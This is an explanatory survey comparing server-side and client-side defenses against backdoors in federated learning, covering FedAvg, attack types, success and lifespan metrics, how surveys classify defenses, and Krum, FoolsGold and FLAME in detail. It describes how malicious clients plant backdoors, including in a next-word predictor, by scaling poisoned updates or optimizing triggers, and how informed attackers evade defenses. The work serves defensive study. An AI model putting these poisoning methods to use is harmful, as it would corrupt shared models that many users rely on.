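# Comparing server-side and client-side defenses against backdoors in federated learning

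## Federated learning, backdoors, and what the server and the clients can each see

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that never leaves the machines holding it. A central server sends the current model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains it a little on its own data, and the server combines the results. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and its name at Google, with phone keyboards and photo apps as intended uses. Google later used it in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in its own keyboard and in the "Hey Siri" recognizer.

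A malicious client can cheat easily because nobody else inspects its data or watches it train. For example, it can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that makes the shared model give an output the attacker chose when an input contains a certain trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses that run on the server, on the honest clients, or on both. What a defense can do depends heavily on what is visible from where it runs.

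### One round of training

Training happens in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual steps. The server picks some of the available clients. Phones usually count as available when they are plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends the chosen clients the current global model and the training program. Each client trains the model on its own data, often for just a pass or two, and uploads its update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it received. The server then aggregates the updates, applies the result to the global model, and starts the next round.

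The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$, stored as a long list of numbers called weights, $S_t$ is the set of clients in that round, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across $S_t$. Suppose three clients hold 100, 100 and 200 examples, and one weight is 0.50. If their updates to that weight are +0.04, +0.02 and −0.01, the weighted average is +0.01 and the new value is 0.51.

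The server has to trust the $n_k$ that each client reports. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a client can lie about the size of its dataset to gain influence. If the first client above reported 10,000 examples, its weight in the average would rise from 25 to 97 percent. Many security papers therefore give every client the same weight, $1/m$ for $m$ clients, and still call the rule FedAvg. Some servers also multiply the average by a server learning rate before adding it to the global model, so that the model moves only part of the way each round.

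Averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't always work. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, but when both started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either one. The server's broadcast gives all the clients in a round the same starting weights.

Client datasets differ because one person's typing or photographs do not represent everybody's. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). It makes honest clients' updates differ too, sometimes by a lot. Experimenters usually imitate this by splitting a public dataset among simulated clients in uneven proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter make the split more uneven.

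### Phones and institutions

Two different kinds of system use the same procedure. In a cross-device system, the clients are phones or other devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at a million to ten billion devices. The server picks 50 to 5,000 of them per round, for 500 to 10,000 rounds, and five percent or more of those picked drop out before finishing. In a cross-silo system, the clients are between 2 and 100 institutions, such as hospitals that are not allowed to pool their records. They are nearly always online, the server can identify each one, and most take part in every round.

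How much one malicious client can do depends partly on how often it takes part in training. If a server selects a thousand phones from ten million in each of a thousand rounds, it fills a million places, so any given phone has roughly a one-in-ten chance of ever taking part. A malicious hospital in a group of ten can take part in every round. Avent and colleagues therefore judge that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant in the cross-device case but could have enormous impact in the cross-silo case.

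Most experiments are an awkward mix of the phone and institution settings. A common set-up has 100 simulated clients and picks 10 at random each round, so it samples clients as a phone deployment would, but from a population as small as a group of institutions. If the attacker controls 10 of the 100, about one poisoned update arrives per round on average. Controlling the same share of ten million phones would mean compromising a million of them.

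### Two kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed patch. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a US street-sign classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a special sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so a buyer testing the model on ordinary signs would have found nothing wrong. Unlike in federated learning, a single malicious trainer controlled the whole training process.

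A semantic trigger is a feature that the input already has. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds and a next-word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Nobody has to alter the input when the model is in use, so an innocent user can set off the backdoor by photographing a green car.

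### What each party sees and controls

The table gives the usual assumptions in research on this problem, where the server is honest and only clients misbehave.

| Party | Sees | Controls | Does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Every update, in every round; the global model | Choice of clients, training settings, aggregation | Any client's data or local training |
| Honest client | Its own data; the global model and training settings in rounds it joins | Its own local training, which follows the prescribed program | Other clients' data and updates |
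| Malicious client | The same as an honest client, plus whatever the attacker's other clients see | Its data, its training and its upload | Honest clients' data and updates |

The server can no longer see individual updates under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only their sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls a compromised client. The attacker can change the client's data, its training procedure and the weights it submits, and can vary all of these from round to round. It cannot control the aggregation rule or how honest clients train. Many papers also assume that the attacker does not know which aggregation rule or defense the server runs. An adaptive attacker, who does know, is harder to defend against.

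The server and the clients each lack information that would help them detect a backdoor. The server can compare the clients' updates and spot an outlier, but with non-IID data the outlier may come from an honest client, such as a phone whose owner writes in an unusual dialect, and the server cannot look at the client's data to check. An honest client can test the global model on real data, but it doesn't know the trigger, and its clean data probably doesn't contain the trigger. It also can't tell which client sent which update.

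### Why one client can matter

Averaging should protect the model. If ten clients take part with equal weight, a poisoned update counts for one tenth of the average, and the nine honest updates mostly outweigh it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who first demonstrated backdoors in federated learning, found that the model did not learn the backdoor when a single malicious client took part in one round and did nothing more than train on poisoned data.

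Plain FedAvg doesn't limit the size of a client's update, so a malicious client can enlarge its update until it outweighs all the other updates in the round combined. This is easiest late in training, when the honest updates pull in different directions and largely cancel. The image experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with 100 clients, 10 of them chosen per round. One malicious client chosen in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate from zero to almost 100 percent without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. The evidence for that success rate is limited, because the test inputs were 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of three held-out pictures.

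In word prediction, an attacker who controlled 8 of about 80,000 clients achieved 50 percent success on average over 100 rounds. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed far more clients, 400 according to the paper's introduction and about 2,000 (2.5 percent of the total) according to its results section.

This is in slight tension with the view that one phone among millions hardly counts, but both can be true because the damage is temporary. The server rarely selects any given phone for training, but when it does, and has no defense, that phone can plant a backdoor that works for a while.

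### Kinds of attack

Four labels recur in the literature on defenses. They overlap, since the first two concern timing and the others concern the trigger.

- In a single-shot attack, malicious clients poison one round only, usually with an enlarged update.
- In a multi-shot attack, they send poisoned updates over many rounds.
- In a split-trigger attack, several malicious clients each train on one piece of a trigger, and the attacker later presents the whole.
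- In an optimized-trigger attack, the attacker computes the trigger from the current model instead of fixing it in advance.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, showed that split triggers owe most of their long-standing reputation for being stronger than one client with the full trigger to an unfair comparison, because the split attack also used more attackers. In 875 simulated training runs, they compared a single attacker with several attackers who all used the full trigger, then compared those several with the same attackers using a split trigger. Adding attackers raised success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. With equal tuning, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by −16.5 to +18.5 points, and the gains came when the pieces were far apart, at the corners of the image. The runs covered patch triggers in image classification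 under FedAvg, so text models may behave differently.

### Three measurements

Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the attacker's target class is "bird". If the model labels 860 images correctly without the trigger, main-task accuracy is 86 percent. If it labels 810 of the 900 non-bird images as "bird" when the trigger is added, the attack success rate (ASR) is 810/900, or 90 percent.

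Lian and colleagues deliberately exclude the birds, because a bird classified as "bird" is not evidence of a backdoor, but not everyone does this. Including those 100 images barely changes the ASR when the attack works (910/1,000 is 91 percent), but it gives a clean model an ASR of about 10 percent instead of about zero. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report such a 10 percent for a patch attack that had failed completely. An ASR of 10 percent in a table of defenses can therefore mean either that the defense fully succeeded or that the attack still works on a few images, depending on whether images of the target class were counted.

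Lifespan measures how long a backdoor survives after the attacker has gone. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, proposed it, usually with a threshold of 50 percent. If the attack ends in round $t_0$,

$$\text{lifespan} = \max\{\,t : \mathrm{ASR}_t > 0.5\,\} - t_0$$

Suppose the attack ends in round 1,000, ASR is 90, 70, 55 and 45 percent over the next four rounds, and ASR stays low after that. The last round above the threshold is 1,003, so the lifespan is 3 rounds.

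Zhang and colleagues describe lifespan in words as the first round in which ASR drops below the threshold, but their formula gives the last round in which ASR is above it. If ASR declines steadily, the two differ by at most one. But ASR does not always decline steadily. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, it dipped after the attack and then rose again. If the backdoor in the example came back to 60 percent in round 1,005 and held until round 1,040, its lifespan would be 4 by the verbal definition and 40 by the formula.

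A backdoor's measured lifespan also depends on how long researchers tracked it after the attack. Of the 19 studies of distributed backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 report no period of purely honest training after the attack, so they provide no evidence about how long the backdoor persists.

### Why honest training tends to erase a backdoor

Once the attacker leaves, updates from honest clients can gradually erase the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which the backdoor depends on a single weight that the attacker has increased. Honest clients also use that weight for the real task, so their updates may push it back down in any later round, and the backdoor's chance of surviving shrinks with each one. In their main experiment, a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50 percent after 11 rounds and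 to zero after 24. With the attack they designed to last longer, accuracy stayed above 50 percent for 67 rounds.

How fast a backdoor fades depends on how much the honest updates disturb the weights it relies on. Backdoors planted early fade quickly because the model is still learning common patterns and the combined updates are large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted near the end of training tend to last a long time. Backdoors with rare triggers also last longer. In their word predictor, 94 percent of the weights are word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each word). Each client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data, so honest updates leave a rarely typed trigger phrase largely undisturbed. They suspect that rarity also explains why green cars made a weaker backdoor than cars in front of a striped wall, since green cars were closer to what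 honest clients already had.

Optimized triggers are the main exception to the rule. In *BackFed*, a benchmark that runs many attacks under shared settings, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let malicious clients poison training for 300 rounds and then tracked the model through 300 honest rounds. On CIFAR-10 with plain FedAvg, two optimized-trigger attacks still succeeded more than 50 percent of the time at the end, so their recorded lifespan of 299 rounds is a minimum. A fixed patch lasted 263 rounds. On a set of handwritten characters, the fixed patch lasted only 48 rounds and one of the two optimized triggers only 40. Dao and colleagues suggest that optimized triggers resemble natural features of the target class. The evidence for this is good, because one of them fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60 percent of the time before any poisoning had begun, and honest training is unlikely to remove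 a weakness that the attacker did not create.

Those lifespans also depend partly on the settings. Dao and colleagues found that a low server learning rate slows both the planting and the removal of a backdoor, and they used a low rate, 0.1, for the defenses they compared. The honest clients' learning rate matters at least as much. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, noticed that the original test of A3FL, one of the two optimized-trigger attacks in BackFed, cut the honest clients' learning rate sharply just as the attack began. When they kept that rate constant at 0.02, with no defense in place, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79 percent, though main-task accuracy also fell by up to 9.7 percent. A defense tested with the original schedule therefore faces a much longer-lasting backdoor than one tested with the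 constant rate, even if both papers name the same attack.

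## How to classify a defense by side, stage and method

Two surveys can both describe a defense correctly but classify it differently, so "client-side" may cover different sets of defenses in each. Asking the same few questions about every defense avoids most of this confusion.

### Four questions

Start with a round of plain FedAvg and write down every step that the defense adds or changes. Then ask about each of those steps:

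1. Does it run on the server, on the honest clients, or on both?
2. At what stage of the round does it run?
3. What does it do to the updates or to the model?
4. What does somebody have to know or hold for it to work?

The easiest way to identify the stage of a defense step is by its inputs and outputs. A local-training step runs on a client before that client uploads anything. A step before aggregation receives separate updates and outputs separate updates, possibly fewer or smaller ones. A step during aggregation combines separate updates into one. A step after aggregation works only on that combined update or on the new global model.

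The stage matters because secure aggregation rules out ordinary server-side steps before or during aggregation, but not after it. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise called Meta-FL. The server splits the chosen clients into groups, sees only each group's securely aggregated total, and ignores groups whose totals look unusual.

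*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) groups defenses by whether they filter updates, re-weigh them or modify them. Krum filters out whole updates, keeping only the one closest to the others. Trimmed mean filters each weight in the model separately, dropping the largest and smallest values that clients sent and averaging the rest. Re-weighing keeps every update but counts some for less. Modification includes shrinking any update that exceeds a size limit. Backdoor defenses require a slightly longer list, because a server can also alter the global model directly, or reject it and go back to an earlier one.

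Whether a defense can be deployed often depends on what it must know or store. Khan and colleagues distinguish knowledge of data from knowledge of updates, and compare how much history three defenses need. Trimmed mean needs only the current round's updates. FLDetector needs updates from the past few rounds because it predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients that keep deviating. FedRecover, which reconstructs a clean model after an attack, needs the updates from the entire original training run. Khan and colleagues note that defenses relying on a consistent history of each client's updates don't suit cross-device systems, where the server doesn't select a given client every round.

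*Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) divides defenders more coarsely, into "regular" and "powerful". A regular defender has only what the server ordinarily sees, while a powerful one has something extra, such as a clean dataset or knowledge of how certain trusted clients train. Dao and colleagues exclude clean validation data on the server from their benchmark because they think it contradicts the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. But when they test Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, as a detector of malicious clients, they assume that the server knows how many malicious updates arrive in each round, which a real server would have to guess.

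Nguyen and colleagues describe a pruning defense that illustrates how to use these questions together. Each client runs its own data through the global model, records how active each neuron is, and sends the server a list of neurons to consider removing, on the theory that neurons with low activity on clean data may serve the backdoor. The server merges the lists into a single ranking and removes neurons in that order, using accuracy on a validation dataset and feedback from clients to decide how many to remove. The defense acts after aggregation, but a heading such as "post-aggregation" would omit that it runs on both sides, alters the model, and needs honest reports from clients as well as some validation data.

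### Six published schemes

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) sorts defenses by where they operate: the server, the client or the communication channel. The channel category contains cryptographic protocols, including secure aggregation, and blockchain-based systems. This category makes sense in a survey that covers attacks on privacy as well as on the model. It is a poor fit for backdoors because hiding individual updates doesn't remove a backdoor and takes away information that many defenses use.

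Nguyen and colleagues sort defenses by time instead, into those used before, during and after aggregation, with no separate category for clients. Wan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both add local training as a fourth stage. Dao and colleagues use the same four categories but call the local-training one "client-side". Khan and colleagues treat method, server knowledge and phase as separate dimensions. They also add a phase after training, for which FedRecover is their only example. Their scheme is the most informative because a reader can look up one property without inferring it from another. However, they built it for poisoning attacks in general, and their experiments cover attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors.

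The schemes look compatible until one follows a single defense through them. The table shows where the surveys place six defenses.

| Defense | Client or local training | Before aggregation | During aggregation | After aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL-WBC | Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues; Dao and colleagues | | Nguyen and colleagues | |
| Krum | | Nguyen and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | Dao and colleagues | |
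| FoolsGold | | Nguyen and colleagues | Wan and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Dao and colleagues | |
| Weak differential privacy | | Wan and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Dao and colleagues |
| CRFL | | | Nguyen and colleagues | Li and colleagues; Dao and colleagues |
| BaFFLe | | | Nguyen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |

Even a defense's name can change from one paper to another. In their survey of wireless federated learning (WFL), Wan and colleagues call FL-WBC "WFL-WBC" and FLAME "WFLAME", so a reader who searches for the original names could easily conclude that the survey omits both.

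### Why the same defense changes category

The clearest disagreement is over FL-WBC, in which honest clients find the part of the model where an attack's effects would persist and perturb it while they train. Nguyen and colleagues write that the perturbation happens during client training, but they classify the defense under aggregation because their stage names also refer to types of method. "Before aggregation" means anomaly detection, "during" means robust training and "after" means repairing the model. They group FL-WBC with CRFL, in which the server clips the global model and adds noise to it, because both perturb weights, even though the two defenses run on different machines at different times.

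With Krum and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, the disagreement is mostly bookkeeping. Both fit the same formula for the combined update:

$$\Delta = \sum_k a_k\,\Delta_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the weight the server gives client $k$'s update. Krum sets one weight to 1 and the rest to 0. Multi-Krum gives equal weights to the updates it keeps, and FoolsGold reduces the weights of the clients it suspects. Suppose four clients send +0.01, +0.02, +0.03 and +0.50 for one number in the model, and the server distrusts the last. It can delete the last value before averaging or take a weighted average with weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Both give +0.02, so the same defense can reasonably be called filtering before aggregation or a new aggregation rule. Dao and colleagues list Multi-Krum among the aggregation rules and then evaluate it among the anomaly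 detectors.

Surveys have a better reason for assigning weak differential privacy to different stages. The defense limits the size of updates (clipping) and adds a small amount of random noise, and the surveys differ on when the noise is added. Li and colleagues describe the server clipping each update and adding noise to it before combining the updates. Dao and colleagues list clipping separately, as an aggregation rule, and place weak differential privacy after aggregation because the server adds the noise to the new global model.

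Where a defense clips matters much more than where it adds noise. To clip separate updates, the server needs access to each one, so Li and colleagues rate weak differential privacy as incompatible with secure aggregation. They rate CRFL as compatible because the server clips only the combined model. The placement of the noise makes little difference by itself. If the server adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of $m$ updates and averages them, the average has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, which the server could have added once at the end.

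A wrong stage label can therefore make a usable defense look unusable. In BaFFLe, clients compare the errors of the new global model with those of earlier ones on their own data, and the server uses their reports to accept or reject the new model. This check doesn't require access to any client's individual update. Nguyen and colleagues say in their text that BaFFLe works with secure aggregation, but their comparison table marks both it and CRFL as needing access to local updates. The evidence favors the text, but an engineer who relied on the table would rule out both defenses for a system that hides updates. Perhaps Nguyen and colleagues count BaFFLe as part of aggregation because the round isn't over until the server accepts the model, but the server still doesn't need to see individual updates.

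Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues avoid these arguments about timing by not dividing defenses into stages, but their server category is very large and includes Krum, weak differential privacy and the pruning defense. They acknowledge that some server defenses combine features of two subcategories, and say they chose the one that best represented each defense.

### Two meanings of "client-side"

"Client-side" can describe where the code runs, or it can describe whom the designers assume to be honest. The two often come apart.

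Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the two sides by trust, with server-side defenses relying on a trusted server and client-side defenses meant for when nobody can assume the server is trustworthy. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues had already argued that without a trusted server, defenses have to run on the clients, and at least some clients have to be honest.

The general rule describes privacy defenses well. With local differential privacy, a client adds noise before uploading anything, so a curious server learns less about the client's data. The client can do this without the server's cooperation. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues note that client-side defenses of this type generally target privacy attacks by the server, and that some also weaken attacks on the model. A survey of both problems could understandably arrive at the general rule.

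The rule mostly fails for backdoors. Dao and colleagues class FL-WBC, FLIP and LeadFL as client-side. In FLIP, clients reconstruct likely triggers and train the model to ignore them, and in LeadFL they add a penalty term to their training objective. All three defenses run their extra computation on the clients, but Dao and colleagues assume a trustworthy server that can change the clients' training process as well as its own aggregation rule. In their software, the server's training protocol usually designates which clients run the defense. Li and colleagues treat the server as the defender in every existing defense they review. Even for FLIP, they describe a defender who has full knowledge of the server and of several trusted clients.

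These defenses also couldn't stop a malicious server from adding a backdoor, because it could alter the global model after the final round, when local training can no longer undo the change. In Ditto, which Khan and colleagues classify under local training, each client trains a personalized model, and a penalty term controls how far that model departs from the global model, which may be poisoned. A client that uses its personalized model is somewhat less exposed to a poisoned global model, though it still learns from it.

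Classifying a defense also means checking whether malicious clients have to run it. Wan and colleagues describe a defense in which the server trains filters on known backdoor types and sends them out with the global model. Clients use the filters to find and blur suspicious areas in their training images. This can clean up a client whose data someone else has poisoned, but it is unreliable if the attacker controls the client's training, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume, because the attacker then also controls whether the filter runs. Wan and colleagues list this restriction among the defense's limitations. PartFedAvg, in which every client sets a random part of its own update to zero, has the same problem unless the server can enforce the rule. FL-WBC, by contrast, only requires honest clients to follow instructions.

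### The classification used from here on

From here on, "server-side" and "client-side" refer only to where a defense's computation runs, and trust is a separate question for each defense. Combining location and trust gives four groups.

| Group | Runs on | Usual stage | Needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject or down-weight suspicious updates | Server | Before or during aggregation | Separate updates, sometimes with a history | Krum, FoolsGold, FLDetector |
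| Limit every update or repair the model | Server | Before or after aggregation, or after training | Separate updates for clipping them; sometimes only the global model | Weak differential privacy, CRFL, FedRecover |
| Change how honest clients train | Honest clients | Local training | Honest clients that follow the prescribed rule | FL-WBC, FLIP, LeadFL |
| Shared | Clients and server | Usually after aggregation | Honest reports from enough clients | BaFFLe, pruning from clients' measurements |

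Server-side defenses fall into two groups, depending on whether they treat some updates worse than others because of how they compare with the rest. Krum and FoolsGold do this, while weak differential privacy applies the same rule to every update. Trimmed mean belongs with Krum because it discards outlying values, even though it never identifies a suspicious client. The stage doesn't determine the group, so Krum stays in the same one whether it is considered to act before or during aggregation.

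The groups are very unequal in size. Khan and colleagues find that most of the defenses they classify run on the server before aggregation. Of the 17 defenses in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, 9 are robust aggregation rules, 6 are anomaly detectors, 1 acts after aggregation and only 1 is client-side. Readers can learn a good deal from a benchmark like that about how server-side defenses differ, but very little about client-side defenses as a class.

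Some defenses belong in more than one category. FLAME filters updates by clustering them, then clips the rest and adds noise, so it belongs to both server-side groups. In FLPurifier, clients first train the model's feature extractor without class labels, which is meant to break the link between a trigger and its target class. The server then gives less weight to clients whose final classification layers differ most from the average. Li and colleagues file FLPurifier under aggregation, which leaves out the change to client training, so it is better to classify the two parts separately. FLPurifier isn't "shared" in the sense used here, because clients send no checks or measurements beyond their ordinary training results.

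Lockdown is harder to classify. The server gives each client a mask that limits which weights it may update, and adjusts the masks during training. Li and colleagues call this pruning before aggregation. Although the server chooses the masks, "client-side" is the better label because they take effect while the clients train. By the same reasoning, the image filters that Wan and colleagues describe are client-side even though the server trains them.

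How pruning is classified depends on who has the data. It is a shared defense when clients measure the neurons and the server removes them. If the server has its own clean data, it can do both steps, and pruning becomes a server-side repair.

Cronus fits this classification worst. Its clients send the server their models' predictions instead of updates, the server combines the predictions, and the clients use the result to train their local models. Khan and colleagues place it in the local training stage, but it also changes what the server aggregates. Most of the defenses in the table could not work in such a system because they need updates.

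## Server-side defenses that reject or down-weight suspicious updates

A client that trains on poisoned data usually sends an update that differs in some measurable way from the honest ones. The defenses in this group measure that difference, then drop the suspicious updates or give them less weight. They differ in what they measure. Krum favors updates that lie close to others, while FoolsGold penalizes updates that are too much alike, so Krum can favor two nearly identical updates that FoolsGold would penalize.

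Each design therefore depends heavily on its assumption about what a malicious update looks like. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues complain that designers have mostly based backdoor defenses on observations of known attacks, without thoroughly understanding how attacks and learning algorithms work. All the defenses below require access to individual updates, so they can't be used with ordinary secure aggregation. The table lists what else the server needs.

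| Defense | Sign of a malicious update | What else the server needs |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Far from its nearest neighbors | A limit on the number of attackers |
| FoolsGold | Too similar to another client's updates | A running total of each client's updates |
| FLAME | Direction differs from the majority's | A noise setting |
| AlignIns | Unusual direction or unusual signs | The global model |
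| FLTrust | Points away from an update computed on clean data | About 100 clean, labeled examples |
| DeepSight | Training data seems to cover few classes | Random inputs |
| BackdoorIndicator | Preserves a test behavior that the server planted | Images unlike the training data |
| MARS | Some neurons look unusually backdoor-like | Nothing more |
| FLDetector | Hard to predict from the client's earlier updates | Several rounds of updates from each client |
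| AGSD | Confident, uniform mistakes on altered images | About 50 images and a trust score for each client |

### Distance: Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum for distributed training in which some machines may send arbitrary values because of faults or sabotage. They proved that no fixed weighted sum of the updates can tolerate even one such machine, because that machine can send a value that makes the sum equal anything.

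An obvious alternative is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This fails against two attackers, because one can send a huge update that drags the center of the group away while the other sends an update at the new center. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates when it computes a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$, $n$ is the number of updates in the round, and $f$ is the largest number of attackers the server expects. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

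Suppose the model has only one weight, five clients send the updates below, and the server expects one attacker. Each score then uses $5-1-2=2$ neighbors.

| Update | Nearest two | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.7 (tied with 1.3) | 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
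| 5.0 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 13.69 + 15.21 | 28.90 |

Krum selects 1.1. Plain averaging would give 1.82, well above the 1.025 average of the first four.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a version of Krum that leaves out the $f$ farthest updates instead of the original $f+1$, so each score includes one more neighbor. In the example, the server would then select 1.0, which would score 0.19, over 1.1, which would score 0.21. The difference hardly matters here, but two programs called Krum can pick different clients from the same updates because of it.

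Krum keeps only one update, so it discards most of the honest clients' work. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, and with $m=4$ it would give 1.025 in the example. Blanchard and colleagues analyzed a slower version that picks one update, removes it, and scores the rest again. They left open whether scoring the updates only once, as most researchers now do, is equally safe.

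*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) proves upper bounds for the single-scoring version. The bounds apply to the worst-case squared distance between the server's result and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. With ten updates and one attacker, this ratio is at most 2.6 for Multi-Krum with $m=9$ and 6.6 for Krum. With three attackers, the bounds are 7.8 (with $m=7$) and 10.2. The variance adds up over every weight in the model, so even a small ratio can leave room for a backdoor in a large network.

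Krum's guarantee requires that $2f+2<n$, so with ten clients per round it covers at most three attackers. It also requires honest updates to be independent draws from the same distribution, and the true update to be much longer than an honest update's typical deviation from it. With ten clients, the true update must be more than nine times as long as this deviation if three are attackers, and more than 4.8 times as long if one is.

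Those conditions are sufficient, so Krum may still work when they don't hold. But Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit the noise once the true update becomes small. This happens late in training, and backdoors inserted then also tend to last longest. Their proof shows that training reaches a region where the model has almost stopped improving on its ordinary task, which can happen even if the model contains a backdoor.

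### Direction: FoolsGold, FLAME and AlignIns

Krum is little use if an attacker can register unlimited clients, because no value of $f$ is then safe. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold for this case, in which one attacker controls many identities, called sybils. In the paper's opening experiment, each of ten honest clients held images of a single handwritten digit. One malicious client that labeled 1s as 7s made the shared model misread 35.9 percent of 1s as 7s, and two such clients raised this to 96.2 percent.

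FoolsGold relies on the fact that sybils share a goal. Their updates should point in similar directions over time, while honest clients with different data should be more varied. In each round the server does the following:

1. It adds each client's new update to the total of that client's earlier ones.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. It can restrict this to the weights that matter most for the output.
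3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client.
4. It reduces a client's similarity to any other client that has a higher maximum, so that an honest client isn't punished for slightly resembling a sybil.
5. It converts the results into weights between 0 and 1, with the least suspicious client at 1.

Suppose clients A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and honest client C has a similarity of 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B. C's highest similarity is 0.3, so step 4 multiplies its similarity to A by 0.3/0.95, which gives about 0.09. Subtracting each client's highest similarity from 1 gives 0.05 for A and B and about 0.91 for C. The final step stretches these differences, so A and B get a weight of 0 and C gets 1.

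FoolsGold doesn't require the server to guess how many attackers there are. In one test with 10 honest clients, it prevented an attack by 990 sybils. It needs at least one honest client with data for every class. Its main limitation, which Fung and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't stop a single malicious client, since that client has no other attacker to resemble. They suggest adding Multi-Krum with $f=1$, and in their test the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of sybils at the same time. They also report that an informed attacker with enough sybils can defeat FoolsGold.

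Fung and colleagues switched off both the running totals and the selection of important weights in most of their experiments, and tested these features separately. The results are therefore weaker evidence for the complete design than they look. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also criticizes FoolsGold for its memory use and because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten clients and 499,500 for a thousand. Fung and colleagues' timing test, which took under 1.5 seconds, went up to only 50 clients.

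*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) also compares directions, but it treats disagreement with the majority as suspicious. It assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious and aims to assume nothing else about the attack or about how the data differ. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients and runs HDBSCAN, which clusters points in dense regions and labels the rest as outliers. FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half the clients, so there can be only one, and the server discards all clients outside it.

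This avoids two problems with earlier defenses that always split clients into two groups and throw out the smaller one. Those defenses lose honest clients when nobody is attacking, and if attackers plant several different backdoors at once, some poisoned updates can end up in the group that is kept.

FLAME then caps the length of each remaining update at the median length of all the updates received, including the discarded ones. If the lengths are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 9.0, the cap is 1.2. The server then averages the updates and adds random noise in proportion to the cap. The cap and the noise are there because the filter can't catch everything. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues accept that an attacker who controls both the direction and the length of its update can make it arbitrarily hard to detect, so the filter is only meant to remove the most damaging updates.

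They give a formula for how much noise is enough, but prove it only for linear models. For neural networks they rely on experiments, and say that proving it is an open problem even when all the data are in one place.

FLAME's description is ambiguous in a way that could mislead anyone reimplementing it. The text describes angles between updates, but the algorithm computes angles between complete local models, which all start from the same global model. If the global model has length 100 and two clients add perpendicular updates of length 1, the cosine similarity is 0 for the updates and about 0.9999 for the models. The two methods could easily produce different clusters.

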